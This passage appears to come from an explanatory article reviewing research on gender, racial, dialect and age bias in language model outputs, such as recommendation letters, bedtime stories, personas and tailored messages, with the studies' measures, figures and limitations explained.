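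Post-training therefore changed the output of OLMo 7B considerably, while the checkpoint study found almost no change in OLMo 2. These results come from different models and also from different tests. A model can learn to mention more women when answering questions and still assign a higher probability to "lazy" than to "diligent" in a sentence about Italy.

### Sentences without gendered words

If links between individual words explained all of the bias, a model should have no preference between "he" and "she" in a sentence whose other words have no link to gender. Belem, Seshadri and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Are Models Biased on Text Without Gender-Related Language?*, using a method called UnStereoEval. They scored each word by the difference between its PMI with "she" and its PMI with "he" in the Pile, a public training corpus. They then chose 500 words with scores near zero,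 had ChatGPT write sentences that included them, and discarded any sentence containing a word with a score too far from zero. They also filtered two existing tests about occupations the same way.

Each sentence came in two versions that differed only in the pronoun, such as "We appreciate that he's here" and "We appreciate that she's here". A model counted as fair on a pair if it made neither version more than 1.65 times as probable as the other, which allows a split of up to about 62 to 38. The 28 models were fair on only 9 to 41 percent of the pairs. In the example above, 22 of them gave the "he" version a higher probability. Larger models did no better. Stricter filtering barely helped, raising fairness on the shortest generated sentences by at most 1.3 percentage points.

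The way PMI works could explain part of this. If "he" is twice as common as "she" in a corpus, a word with a score of zero will still appear near "he" twice as often. A model that had learned the corpus perfectly might then make the "he" version about twice as probable and fail the test. This would fit the results for sentences about occupations, where every model preferred "he" overall.

But it cannot explain the generated sentences, where some models leaned strongly the other way. Among the shortest of these sentences, the share of pairs in which MPT 30B favored "she" was 58 percentage points higher than the share in which it favored "he". Mixtral favored "he" by 52 points.

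Combinations of words may be responsible for the remaining bias, because the filter checks each word separately. Schwartz and Stanovsky give the example of "not very good". Many of the models also learned from corpora other than the Pile, and the same words may have different associations in those corpora. Belem and colleagues searched the sentences for hidden patterns and found no obvious ones, and the six people who checked samples judged almost all of them neutral. Nobody can yet predict all of a model's bias from word counts, though they predict much of it.

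### Does post-training remove bias?

Post-training works well on the most direct tests. In *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 questions that invited a stereotyped guess but contained too little information to answer. The model correctly declined to guess 98 percent of the time.

Bai and colleagues then borrowed an indirect method from psychology. The model receives a shuffled list of words and writes one of two labels, such as "girl" or "boy", after each. The score is the sum of the shares of words in each category that received the stereotypical label, minus 1. Zero means no bias and 1 means a perfectly stereotypical sorting. In one response, GPT-4 gave "girl" to five of seven arts subjects and "boy" to five of seven sciences, for a score of 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. Across eight post-trained models, they found bias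 on 19 of 21 stereotypes.

Larger models tended to score higher. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* (2026) found a similar pattern in a test with medical subjects, where DeepSeek-Chat scored 0.47 and a tiny version of Qwen3 scored 0.22. The study suggests that more capable models learn deeper stereotypes. The gap could also arise because a tiny model is worse at sorting words.

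These models had all been post-trained, so the results don't show what post-training itself did. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama 3 70B before and after post-training. When asked directly whether "black" was related to guilt, weapons and other negative things, the model gave biased answers 49.6 percent of the time before post-training and 8.1 percent after. But when asked to pair "black" and "white" with such words, it gave "black" the negative ones 64.1 percent of the time before and 91.4 percent after, where 50 percent would be neutral.

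Sun and colleagues attribute the bias to the post-trained model treating "black" in a word list as a color, so that any training it had about race does not take effect. The model's internal activity supports this explanation, and the bias fell when they inserted activity from a prompt that was plainly about race. But the explanation also weakens their main result. English links black with bad things in many phrases unrelated to people, and a model that treats the word as a color may be repeating those associations. When the researchers used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead, the post-trained model's rate was 38.5 percent, below the neutral point. The word-list result therefore does not show that post-training makes models more prejudiced against Black people in general.

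In some newer models, much of the measured association disappears when the model reasons (writes out intermediate steps before answering). *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) repeated the sorting test on 15 stereotypes. With reasoning, the average score of Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 0.59 to 0.18. OpenAI's o3, which always reasons, scored 0.13, against 0.41 for GPT-4.1, which does not. The scores of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 hardly changed. Reasoning did not similarly reduce associations for neutral words that often appear with negative ones, such as "cause" with "damage". It therefore seems to affect social stereotypes specifically, not word associations in general.

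Tests with dialect come closer to ordinary use than the artificial task of sorting words. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, showed models short texts in African American English and standard American English, for example "I be so happy" and "I am so happy". Without mentioning race, they asked what the writer was like, which job would suit the writer, or whether a court should convict the writer of an unspecified crime. The models chose conviction for 68.7 percent of the texts in African American English and 62.1 percent of those in standard American English.

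To measure the effect of post-training, Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with its successor GPT-3.5, which had been trained with human feedback. They rated the adjectives each model produced on a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). When the question named African Americans, the average rose from 0.22 to 1.05. When only the dialect indicated race, the average was −1.15 before and −1.03 after, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap between open and hidden attitudes widened because only the open ones clearly improved. They point out that common feedback datasets contain no examples that would train a model to treat the two dialects equally.

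Later models show the same weakness. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, asked three of them to rate pairs of tweets for traits such as intelligence and rudeness. The models rated the tweets in African American English less favorably, and the difference grew when they rated both versions together, as software that ranks job candidates might. It grew further when the prompt named the dialects. Kondapally and colleagues regard this last finding as contrary to the earlier work, but the two studies tested different things. Hofmann and colleagues named a group of people without showing the models any text, whereas Kondapally and colleagues named the dialect of a tweet that the models were shown.

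*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) reports the widest test, which covers 19 models, including GPT-5. The models answered yes-or-no questions about short texts that existed in both dialects. For the versions in African American English, the share of "yes" answers was 77 percentage points lower on whether the tone was professional and 31 points lower on whether the writer was hireable. Every model showed both gaps. The low rating for professional tone might partly reflect how many employers read the dialect, but that does not explain the result for intelligence, which was 18 points lower on average.

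In a second experiment, Törnberg put different first names into otherwise identical biographies. The effects were far smaller, and the effect on hireability ran in the opposite direction. All 19 models rated people with Black names as slightly more hireable than people with white names, by 3 points on average, and people with Arab names as more hireable by 8. Yet 18 of the 19 also rated people with Black names as less self-disciplined. Törnberg suggests that developers have overcorrected the bias that auditors check most often, which is bias against minority names in hiring. This is an inference, because the study includes no models from before post-training. If it is right, an audit that only swapped the names on job applications would find a small advantage for Black applicants and miss the large penalty for their dialect.

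## How does bias show in the choice of words?

Psychologists often sort descriptions of people by two themes, agency and communion. Agentic words, such as "confident" and "ambitious", present a person as leading, deciding and achieving, while communal words, such as "caring" and "kind", present a person as warm, helpful and easy to get along with. Both are praise, so a measure of how positive a text is can miss the difference. *Gender and culture bias in letters of recommendation* explains the link to gender with social role theory, which holds that people form their ideas about men and women from the roles they see them in, and so come to expect agency from men and communion from women.

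Agentic language matters in letters and reviews because readers associate agency with achievement. Wan and colleagues cite research in which agentic descriptions made candidates seem more hirable than communal ones did. Human letter writers have often favored men in this way. *Can AI Mitigate Bias in Writing Letters of Recommendation?* cites an older study in which "successful" appeared in 7 percent of letters for men and 3 percent of letters for women. The nouns "accomplishment" and "achievement" appeared in 13 percent of letters for men and 3 percent of letters for women. Kaplan, Palitsky and colleagues (2024), in *What’s in a Name?*, add that letters for women more often contain faint endorsements such as "She can do the job", where a man might be called "the best for the job".

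Gender bias in letters written by people varies, though. *Education Research*, an analysis of 431 letters for applicants to neurology training programs, found no significant gender differences in its main comparison. A model that learned from many kinds of letters may therefore be more biased than people in some fields and less biased than people in others.

### Measuring a difference in words

One common measure is the odds ratio. The odds of a word are the number of times it appears divided by the number of times some other word appears in its place. Suppose letters about men contain 10,000 adjectives, of which 60 are "confident", and letters about women also contain 10,000, of which 40 are "confident". Then

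odds ratio = (60 ÷ 9,940) / (40 ÷ 9,960) ≈ 1.50

A value of 1 means no difference, a value above 1 means the word is more typical of letters about men, and a value below 1 means it is more typical of letters about women.

For a rare word, the odds ratio is almost the same as the simple ratio of the two frequencies, here 60 to 40. For a common word, the odds ratio is further from 1 than the simple ratio is. In the earlier invented example, "leader" appeared in 30 percent of letters about men and 18 percent of letters about women. That is 1.67 times as often, but the odds ratio is (30 ÷ 70) / (18 ÷ 82), or 1.95, so reading it as "nearly twice as often" overstates the gap.

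In the first part of their 2023 study, Wan and colleagues used odds ratios to compare the letters for Kelly and Joseph. They asked ChatGPT for 120 letters, one for each combination of the two names, five ages and twelve occupations. Single words were too rare to compare in so few letters, so they counted lists of related words. The odds ratio was 1.18 for agentic words, 0.91 for communal words, 0.84 for words about personal life and 1.00 for professional words. These differences are modest and come from 60 letters per name.

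### Letters based on a biography

People who ask for a reference letter usually supply some facts, and the main part of the study imitated this. Wan and colleagues took biographies from Wikipedia and made a man's and a woman's version of each, with new names and matching pronouns. They gave these to ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, and collected 6,028 letters, half about each gender. Classifiers then labelled every sentence as formal or informal, positive or negative, and agentic or communal. To compare the men's and women's letters, the researchers used a t-statistic:

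t = (average share for men − average share for women) ÷ standard error of the difference

The test statistic was 10.47 for agentic sentences and 5.93 for positive ones, and chance would almost never produce values that high. For formal sentences it was 1.48, which is below the usual threshold for statistical significance.

A t-statistic measures how certain a difference is, and with thousands of letters even a slight difference becomes certain. If the scores varied about equally for both genders, a t-statistic of 10.47 corresponds to a gap of roughly 0.27 standard deviations in agency, and 5.93 to about 0.15 in positivity, both small by the usual conventions. The example sentence pairs that Wan and colleagues chose are more striking. From the same biography, the model wrote that a woman "takes pride in her work" and collaborates well, and that a man was "a true original, unafraid to speak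 his mind".

Wan and colleagues also examined what the model had made up. They had another model check each sentence of a letter against the biography, and counted any unsupported sentence as invented. Compared with the letters as a whole, the invented sentences were less agentic in letters about women, and more positive and more formal in letters about men. The researchers conclude that the model amplifies gender bias when it invents details.

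Their tests support less than that. They checked only whether the invented sentences scored lower than the full letter for women and higher for men. For agency in the men's letters, the p-value was 1.00, which a one-sided test gives when the difference clearly runs the other way. The invented sentences were therefore less agentic for men too, perhaps because a model with no facts left writes general pleasantries. Showing amplification would require comparing the gap between men and women in the invented sentences with the gap in the rest of the letter.

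Invention may still leave more room for stereotypes, since a biography restricts what the model can say about a person's career but not their personality. The published examples fit this idea. The model invented an "easygoing nature" for one woman and "natural comedic talent" for a man.

### Do the letters always favor men?

The pattern was less regular in later tests. Kaplan and colleagues registered their hypotheses in advance and collected 1,400 letters from ChatGPT, again using GPT-3.5. They used 100 historically male and 100 historically female names with six requests. For four of the requests, letters for women's names contained more communal words or more of the words that guides to fair letter writing advise against, such as "hardworking" and "helpful".

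The difference in agentic words depended on the request. Letters for "an early career award" used fewer agentic words for women's names than for men's, while letters for an "outstanding biological scientist career achievement and innovation award" used more. Requests about a research position produced no significant difference.

The results also depended on the individual name. Kaplan and colleagues repeated the request for the early career award 100 times for Mary and 100 times for James. Mary's letters contained more agentic words than James's, although the same request had produced fewer agentic words for women's names as a group than for men's. An audit that used only those two names would have got the direction of the bias wrong.

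Results for a newer model are inconclusive. In *Does ChatGPT Show Gender Bias When Drafting Letters of Recommendation*, Mao, Glenn and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT-5 in October 2025 with 30 pairs of requests for letters recommending applicants to orthopaedic surgery programs. In each pair, one applicant was named Hannah and the other Eric. Agentic words made up 2.11 percent of Hannah's letters and 2.15 percent of Eric's. Communal words made up about 0.9 percent of both.

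The study found four significant differences in other kinds of words. Hannah's letters had more personal pronouns, auxiliary verbs and words about communication than Eric's. When both applicants were named Alex and only the pronouns differed, the letters about women had more "prosocial" words, such as "loyal" and "dependable". But the study made about 60 comparisons, and at the usual threshold one would expect around three to look significant by chance. The prosocial result is the strongest of the four, but Hannah's and Eric's letters show no such difference.

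The study also does not show that the old bias has gone. With thirty pairs, it could reliably detect only a gap of about 0.53 standard deviations or more. The agency gap in the 2023 letters was about half that size, so Mao and colleagues would probably have missed a gap that small.

Word lists can also miss a gap because they leave out words that nobody would think of as stereotypes. Leininger and colleagues found no consistent difference in agentic and communal words across the German résumés they studied. Yet their classifier correctly identified the gender behind 82.5 percent of the résumés from GPT-4o-mini and 87.7 percent of those from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The best clue was *Fachkraft*, a gender-neutral word for a skilled worker, which was typical of women's résumés. In men's résumés, Gemini more often used *Profi*, short for "professional".

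### Bedtime stories for daughters and sons

*Once Upon a Bias* (Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues, 2026) collected enough text to measure even small differences precisely. Sixteen models were asked to write short bedtime stories in English. Each prompt specified a narrator, such as a mother, an uncle or a family doctor, and the gender and family's country of origin of the child hearing the story. The prompt gave no hint of what the child liked and left the main character's gender open. With 12 narrators, 35 countries, two genders and five repeats of every prompt for each model, the planned total was 67,200 stories. After refusals and failed attempts were removed, 62,873 remained.

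They counted words from published dictionaries of agency, communion and other themes, leaving out negated uses. The counts cover the whole story, so a brave dragon adds to the agency count as much as a brave girl does. To compare the counts, they used a log-rate ratio:

G = ln (rate in stories for sons ÷ rate in stories for daughters)

Agency words appeared 34.88 times per 1,000 words in stories for sons and 32.14 times in stories for daughters, so G = ln(34.88 ÷ 32.14) = 0.082. The logarithm makes increases and decreases comparable, since a doubling gives +0.69, a halving gives −0.69, and no change gives 0.

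Comparing overall rates can be misleading when some stories are missing. Suppose that one model uses 45 agency words per 1,000 and another uses 17, in stories for both sons and daughters. If the second model refuses half of the requests for sons, the average rate is 31 for daughters but almost 36 for sons. The sons' stories then seem to have 15 percent more agency words, although each model uses them at the same rate for both. This is a real risk in the study, because the models' rates in stories for daughters ranged from 16.88 for GPT-OSS 20B to 45.55 for Gemma 3 12B.

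Muthukumarana and colleagues therefore compared stories within matched contexts, each of which combines one model, one narrator and one country. They fitted this equation to the word counts:

ln(expected count) = ln(total words) + αₖ + θx

Here *x* is +1 for sons and −1 for daughters. αₖ is a separate constant for each context *k*, so it absorbs any effect of the model, narrator or country that applies equally to sons and daughters. The remaining difference between them is 2θ, the adjusted log-rate ratio. As a percentage, this difference is 100 × (e^(2θ) − 1).

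| Words about | Rate for daughters | Rate for sons | Adjusted change, daughters to sons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 32.14 | 34.88 | +8.5% |
| Communion | 49.33 | 46.00 | −6.7% |
| Assertiveness | 16.45 | 19.56 | +18.9% |
| Ability | 21.08 | 23.82 | +13.0% |
| Sociability | 37.77 | 32.31 | −14.4% |
| Morality | 30.67 | 31.20 | +1.7% |
| Family | 4.99 | 4.81 | −3.7% |

The rates are per 1,000 words. The adjustment made almost no difference for agency because few stories were missing. The 95 percent confidence interval is about 7.8 to 9.3 percent, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

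Words about morality were slightly more frequent overall in stories for sons, but those about a lack of morality were 19 percent more frequent, perhaps because these stories contain more wrongdoing. Career words were more than twice as frequent in stories for sons, but this is weak evidence because the career list has only eight entries and the stories contained 320 matches in total.

### The same tilt by different routes

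Subtracting the log-rate ratio for communion from the one for agency gives 0.082 − (−0.069) = 0.151, which means the ratio of agency words to communion words was about 16 percent higher in stories for sons. The ratio was higher for sons in all fifteen models that produced enough stories for a separate estimate, and the difference was statistically significant in all but Mistral 7B. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest estimate, 0.402, which means its ratio was 49 percent higher for sons. It is one of the newer models in the study, so the difference is not limited to older ones.

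Two models can have a similar tilt for different reasons. Gemma 3 12B used about 10 percent more agency words for sons than for daughters and almost the same number of communion words for both. GPT-4.1 used nearly the same number of agency words for both but about 6 percent fewer communion words for sons. More adventurous stories for daughters would reduce Gemma's gap, while the more obvious remedy for GPT-4.1 would be warmer stories for sons. Someone who looked only at the combined score could not tell which change each model needed.

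Small effects can also be unstable, as GPT-4.1's results show. Across five repeats, each with up to 420 stories per gender, the log-rate ratio for agency varied between about −0.02 and +0.03, so some repeats had slightly more agency words for daughters and others slightly more for sons. A single run, even with over 800 stories, could therefore have suggested that GPT-4.1 gives daughters more agency, or that it gives them less, when the evidence supports neither. The ratio for communion was negative in every repeat, between about −0.09 and −0.04.

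Averaged over the models, the gaps had the same direction for every narrator and every country, but their size varied a lot. The agency gap was close to zero for families from the Philippines and about 16 percent for families from Iran. Some models reversed the pattern for some countries. The gaps in agency and communion were nearly the same when the narrator was male, but the gap in sociability was wider. Sons' stories had 11 percent fewer sociability words than daughters' when a woman told them, and 18 percent fewer when a man did.

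The traits a prompt asks for can also affect which gendered words a model uses. Masoudian, Escobedo and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes*, asked five models for children's stories without specifying anyone's gender, and counted gendered words such as names and pronouns. When the prompt mentioned no trait, about 72 percent of the gendered words in GPT-4o's stories were male. The share fell to about 61 percent when the prompt asked for one trait that psychologists associate with stereotypes of women, such as empathy, and rose to about 76 percent when it asked for one associated with stereotypes of men, such as assertiveness.

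### How much do such differences matter?

The difference is too small to notice in a single bedtime story. The average story for a daughter contained about 6.0 agency words and 9.2 communion words, compared with about 6.5 and 8.6 for a son. Someone who read one story of each kind and guessed that the one with more agency words was for the son would be right only about 56 percent of the time, even if the counts varied no more than chance alone would produce. Over a year of nightly stories, a daughter would hear about 2,200 agency words, and a son would hear roughly 185 more.

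It is unknown whether that affects a child, and Muthukumarana and colleagues say they have not shown psychological harm. The counts are also an imperfect guide to what a story is like, since human ratings of 50 pairs of stories agreed fairly well with the communion counts but only weakly with the agency counts.

They also have no bedtime stories written by people, so they can't tell whether the models exaggerate a human habit. Huang, Vishnubhotla and Rudzicz (2024) make this comparison for another kind of fiction in *The GPT-WritingPrompts Dataset*. They took about 97,000 story ideas from a Reddit forum and compared the users' stories with those GPT-3.5 wrote from the same ideas. They inferred the main character's traits in each story and scored them on six scales. The table gives the average score for female characters minus the average for male characters, in standard deviations.

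| Scale | Human writers | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | +0.05 | +0.13 |
| Active | −0.08 | −0.13 |
| In control | −0.06 | −0.08 |
| Powerful | −0.07 | −0.15 |
| Appearance | +0.14 | +0.20 |
| Intellect | −0.04 | −0.07 |

Both people and the model portrayed women differently from men in the same six ways, and the model's gap was larger each time. This is weak evidence that the model amplifies bias. Huang and colleagues report no statistical test of whether the gaps differ in size, and the stories about men and women are not matched because writers were often free to choose the character's gender. The model is also several years old.

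In a more recent experiment, by contrast, a language model showed a smaller gender gap in its wording than people did. For *Contaminated Collaboration*, Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026) had 123 students write career plans for people in short biographies that differed only in name and pronouns. Students who worked without AI used agentic sentences more often for men than for women, with a gap of 11.7 percentage points. Llama 3.3 70B, writing alone from the same biographies, had a gap of 1.9 points, too small to distinguish from chance. However, the human figure comes from only 40 essays, and the model's prompt included an instruction to avoid gender stereotypes.

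A model's wording can also spread into what people write. Hossain and colleagues gave a third group of students a version of Llama that they had secretly instructed to follow gender stereotypes. These students wrote the final text themselves, but their gap was 24.2 points. Their essays about men were roughly as agentic as the other students', and nearly all of the change was in their essays about women.

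## How does bias show in framing and emphasis?

A text can be polite and full of praise and still describe people differently because of their group. The difference is then in the framing, which includes the aspects of a person or event the text stresses and how forceful its language is. For example, one profile of a scientist may focus on her experiments and another on her struggle to be taken seriously, though both use equally kind words. A comparison based on lists of agentic and communal words could easily miss this difference.

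### Praise that sets people apart

*Marked Personas* (Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky, 2023) presents a method for looking for such differences without listing suspicious words beforehand. The method builds on the linguistic concept of markedness. English marks a plural with "-s" and leaves the singular bare. Similarly, American writers often mention that someone is Black or Asian but seldom that someone is white. The researchers therefore treated white people and men as the unmarked defaults and searched for words that set other groups apart from them.

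They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write 2,700 short self-portraits, or personas, from prompts such as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself." The prompts covered every combination of five ethnic groups and three genders equally often. To find the distinguishing words, the researchers used the logarithm of the odds ratio, adjusted for rare words:

δ = ln [(y₁ + α) ÷ (n₁ + α₀ − y₁ − α)] − ln [(y₂ + α) ÷ (n₂ + α₀ − y₂ − α)]

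z = δ ÷ √[1 ÷ (y₁ + α) + 1 ÷ (y₂ + α)]

Here *y* is the number of times the word appears in each set of texts, and *n* is the total number of words in the set. α is a small amount added to the word's count, which depends on how common the word is in general, and α₀ is the sum of these amounts for all words. A word is treated as distinguishing if *z* is above 1.96.

Suppose each set has 10,000 words and α₀ is 1,000. "Resilience" appears 30 times in one set and 5 times in the other, with α = 2. Its odds ratio is about 4.6 and its *z* is 3.6, so it passes the test. A rare word that appears 3 times in one set and never in the other, with α = 0.2, has an odds ratio of 16 but a *z* of only 1.2, so it fails. For a combined group such as Black women, a word had to pass the test twice, once against white personas and once against men's personas.

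The personas were very positive, with an average sentiment of 0.83 for GPT-4 and 0.93 for GPT-3.5 on a scale from −1 to 1. None of the top distinguishing words was negative. But the models praised different groups for different things. "Strength", "resilience" and "community" distinguished Black personas, while "heritage" distinguished Asian and Latino ones. GPT-4's persona of a white man mentioned that his skin reddens if he forgets his sunscreen, and its persona of an Asian woman said her eyes held "the stories and secrets of my ancestry".

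The words "resilient" and "resilience" appeared mainly in AI-written personas of Black women and other women of color. Cheng and colleagues cite research that links the ideal of the Strong Black Woman to psychological distress and poor health, and they argue that praising people for enduring hardship makes the hardship seem normal. That research concerns people who live with the ideal, not people who read the personas, so it is an inference that the personas cause harm.

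Some of the praise may come from attempts to avoid stereotypes. In the personas GPT-3.5 wrote, "independent" was a distinguishing word only for women, and "leader" and "powerful" were distinguishing words only for Black people. Mentioning a quality only for groups that have historically been denied it suggests that it is remarkable in them. Cheng and colleagues could not test whether attempts to avoid stereotypes led to the praise, because OpenAI had not published its methods for reducing bias.

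A fixed word list would have been misleading here. On a published list of stereotypes about Black people, GPT-3.5's white personas scored higher than its Black ones, because the model described both as "tall" and "athletic". The list also did not cover an image in one of GPT-4's personas, a crown of hair passed down through generations of strong women.

The researchers also collected 30 stories for each group and found the same pattern. Apart from words naming the group, only "town" and "shop" distinguished the stories about unmarked groups. Stories about Asian characters featured martial arts, and in stories about women of color, the characters were "determined" and "worked hard".

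Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, applied the method to five newer open models, and the themes of resilience and heritage returned. Nonbinary, Hispanic and Middle Eastern personas had the most distinguishing words and tended to be the most alike within their group, while men's were among the most varied. Every prompt was in English, yet up to 10.5 percent of the texts for Hispanic personas were in another language, against at most 0.8 percent for other ethnic groups. (The wording of the prompt also affected how stereotyped the personas were.)

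The prompts for white personas also named a race, but the models still wrote about other subjects. This partly answers the objection that a prompt containing only race and gender leaves a model little else to write about. Lutz and colleagues add that there is little evidence that race and gender alone distinguish how real people describe themselves.

### How forcefully a message speaks

Campaigns and advertisers often tailor messages to particular groups, and a language model can write a separate version for each group. In *Who Gets Which Message?*, Islam (2026) had GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large 2.1 write 50-word messages urging people to support either fossil fuels or clean energy. Each prompt specified the reader's gender and one of four age groups. The prompts for the main set of 1,320 messages also specified an American region and a theme, such as patriotism or the economy.

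To compare how forcefully the messages speak, Islam defines a Persuasion Bias Index with three parts:

agency = (high-agency verbs − low-agency verbs) ÷ (high-agency verbs + low-agency verbs)

certainty = (certain words − hedges) ÷ (certain words + hedges)

commands = 0.1 × number of imperative verbs

index = agency + certainty + commands

High-agency verbs present someone as acting and in control, and low-agency verbs present someone as passive. Words that express certainty include "will" and "must", and hedges include "might" and "could". A part with nothing to count contributes zero.

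Two invented messages show how the index works. The first is "Take charge of your bills. Solar panels will cut your costs, and you will win." The second is "Perhaps you worry about your bills. Solar panels might help, and we will wait until you need them. Ask a neighbor." The table is based on an assumed but plausible sorting of the verbs.

| | First message | Second message |
|---|---|---|
| High-agency verbs | take, cut, win | help |
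| Low-agency verbs | none | worry, wait, need |
| Certain words | will, will | will |
| Hedges | none | perhaps, might |
| Imperatives | take | ask |
| Agency | 1 | −0.50 |
| Certainty | 1 | −0.33 |
| Commands | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| **Index** | **2.1** | **−0.73** |

In the main set, all three models wrote more forcefully to men:

| Model | Index, women | Index, men | Certainty, women | Certainty, men |
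|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | 0.56 | −0.19 | −0.06 |
| Llama 3.3 | −0.01 | 0.12 | −0.32 | −0.18 |
| Mistral Large 2.1 | 0.17 | 0.23 | −0.26 | −0.14 |

The gap in certainty is statistically significant for every model, and the gap in the full index is significant for all but Mistral. The gap in commands is small and runs the other way, with each model giving more of them to women, but it is significant only for Mistral.

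Part of the certainty gap might reflect more frequent use of "together, we can" in messages to women, because the index counts "can" as a hedge. One of the lowest-scoring examples tells women that "together, we can power our homes and careers", which expresses encouragement rather than doubt. The agency result is even less reliable. In the published examples, the score apparently counts the nouns in "sun, wind, and waves" and "fishing trips" as verbs, and only 70 of Llama's 440 messages contained any verb that it could use. Islam did not test the messages on readers, so the index describes their style but does not show which ones persuade.

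A smaller set of messages came from prompts with no region or theme. Islam considered its 16 messages per model too few for the index, so the comparison uses odds ratios, men relative to women, for groups of words. Agentic words were more typical of messages to men, with ratios of 4.0 for GPT-4o, 4.2 for Mistral and 1.4 for Llama. Words about home and family were more typical of messages to women, with ratios of about 0.4 for all three models. Islam concludes that adding context amplifies the disparities, but showing this would require the same measure with and without context, and the index is available only for messages with context.

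The results for age are less regular. With context, GPT-4o and Llama wrote most forcefully to people aged 45 to 64, with average scores of 0.57 and 0.14. Mistral wrote least forcefully to that group (0.10) and most forcefully to people over 65 (0.32). The main pattern shared by all three models was less formal writing to people aged 18 to 24. The published odds ratios for text written without context are hard to interpret. For words about warmth, they are above 1 for all four age groups, which should not happen when each group is compared with the other three.

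### One news story for 42 readers

A model can also frame the same facts differently for different readers. *GPF-LIVENEWS* (Haque, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that uses fresh news, which models are less likely to have learned in advance than a fixed set of test items. The software takes a headline and short description from the BBC or Reuters and inserts them into seven questions, such as how the news affects the reader's community or how the reader should feel about it. Each question begins with "I am", followed by one of 42 identities, such as "Muslim", "Rural American" or "Senior Citizen". One news item produces 7 × 42 = 294 prompts for each model.

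The software then compares the answers within one category of identity, such as religion. It converts each answer into a list of numbers and calculates the average distance over all pairs of identities:

dispersion = average of (1 − similarity of the two answers)

Some of this distance is due to chance, so where repeated answers to the same prompt are available, the protocol subtracts the average distance between them. It also includes prompts that mention no identity, and prompts with meaningless labels like "Group A", to check whether a label of any kind changes the answer.

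Across 23 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, answers differed most when the models were asked which actions or policies in the article would affect the reader's life. The average score for that question was 0.072, compared with about 0.05 for questions about the article's impact or significance. Identities based on gender and sexuality produced more variation (0.070) than those based on religion (0.040) or politics (0.039). Scores for variation in emotional tone were nearly the same everywhere, between 0.50 and 0.52.

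Haque and colleagues conclude that models shift what they emphasize more than they shift their tone. Their results do not quite support this, because the two are scored on different scales. The flat scores for tone mean that it varies by about the same amount whatever the question or identity, not that it varies little. Another problem is that the measure of content compares answers by their words, giving more weight to rarer ones, so two answers can make the same point and still count as far apart.

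Variation between answers is not necessarily bias. A report on the job market has different consequences for a student and a pensioner, and the instructions in this test told the model to act as an expert on how news affects demographic groups. A model that gave everyone the same answer would get a good (low) score even if that answer suited only one group. Haque and colleagues accept this and treat a high score as a reason for a person to read the answers. Their pilot did not include that step, so it shows where models adapt to the reader but not where they stereotype.

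### Who solves the problem

In a story, framing includes the plot. A character may be wise and beloved while other people make all the decisions. Sojib and colleagues looked for this pattern in their stories about everyday subjects, comparing 198 about "an older adult" with 198 about "a younger adult". Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 70B each wrote a third of the stories. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, read each story and recorded who solved the main problem and who helped.

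Older protagonists solved the problem themselves in 46 percent of the stories and younger ones in 57 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant. The average also hides a contrast between the models:

| Model | Younger protagonist solves it | Older protagonist solves it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 58% | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 48% | 47% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64% | 33% |

Llama, the oldest of the three, accounts for practically the whole gap.

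The pattern was more consistent in who helped the characters. Older protagonists received help from someone younger in 55 percent of the stories and from someone their own age in only 8 percent. Younger protagonists received help about as often, but it came about equally from older people and from friends their own age. The older characters were therefore not much more dependent on help, but when someone taught them something, such as online banking, that person was nearly always younger.

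Reading the stories closely, Sojib and colleagues found that help sometimes turned into control. In one, a daughter decides to renovate her father's longtime home and tells him "It's for your safety, Dad". In another, a refrigerator locks away an older person's protein for the person's own protection. The researchers do not report how common such scenes are.

Praise could also carry an assumption about age. Llama introduced one heroine with "Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change". GPT-5 wrote of an older woman who learned to give presentations "without apologizing for her age". Both women succeed, and a sentiment score would rate their stories as positive. But presenting their success as surprising assumes that older people stop learning.

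The prompt may have encouraged some of this, because it asked for a story "for an older adult", which could refer to the intended reader. In the models' stories, "older" meant a median age of 72. Gemini named 64 of its 66 older protagonists Arthur, so its stories are less varied than you would expect from their number.

### When nobody mentions gender

Emphasis also includes what a writer leaves out. Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026), in *Neutrality Bites*, asked six models to continue a story in which an animal announces that it must go somewhere, such as a river or a farm. The prompt did not give the animal's gender. The researchers recorded the pronouns in 23,800 continuations about seven kinds of animal and compared them with those in 1,327 continuations written by people, all set at a river.

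| Writer | "He" | "She" | "It", "they" or no pronoun |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 65.2% | 1.8% | 33.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.7% | 1.7% | 35.6% |
| GPT-4o | 40.2% | 2.8% | 57.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 34.3% | 3.8% | 62.0% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 27.9% | 0.2% | 71.9% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 11.5% | 3.2% | 85.3% |
| All models, river only | 31.6% | 2.8% | 65.6% |
| People, river only | 39.8% | 13.4% | 46.7% |

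The models avoided gender more often than people did, which makes them look fairer by that measure, but they avoided "she" much more than "he". In the river stories, they used "he" about a fifth less often than people did and "she" about four-fifths less often. When the models gave an animal a gender, it was male 92 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for people. More than half of the few female animals were cats.

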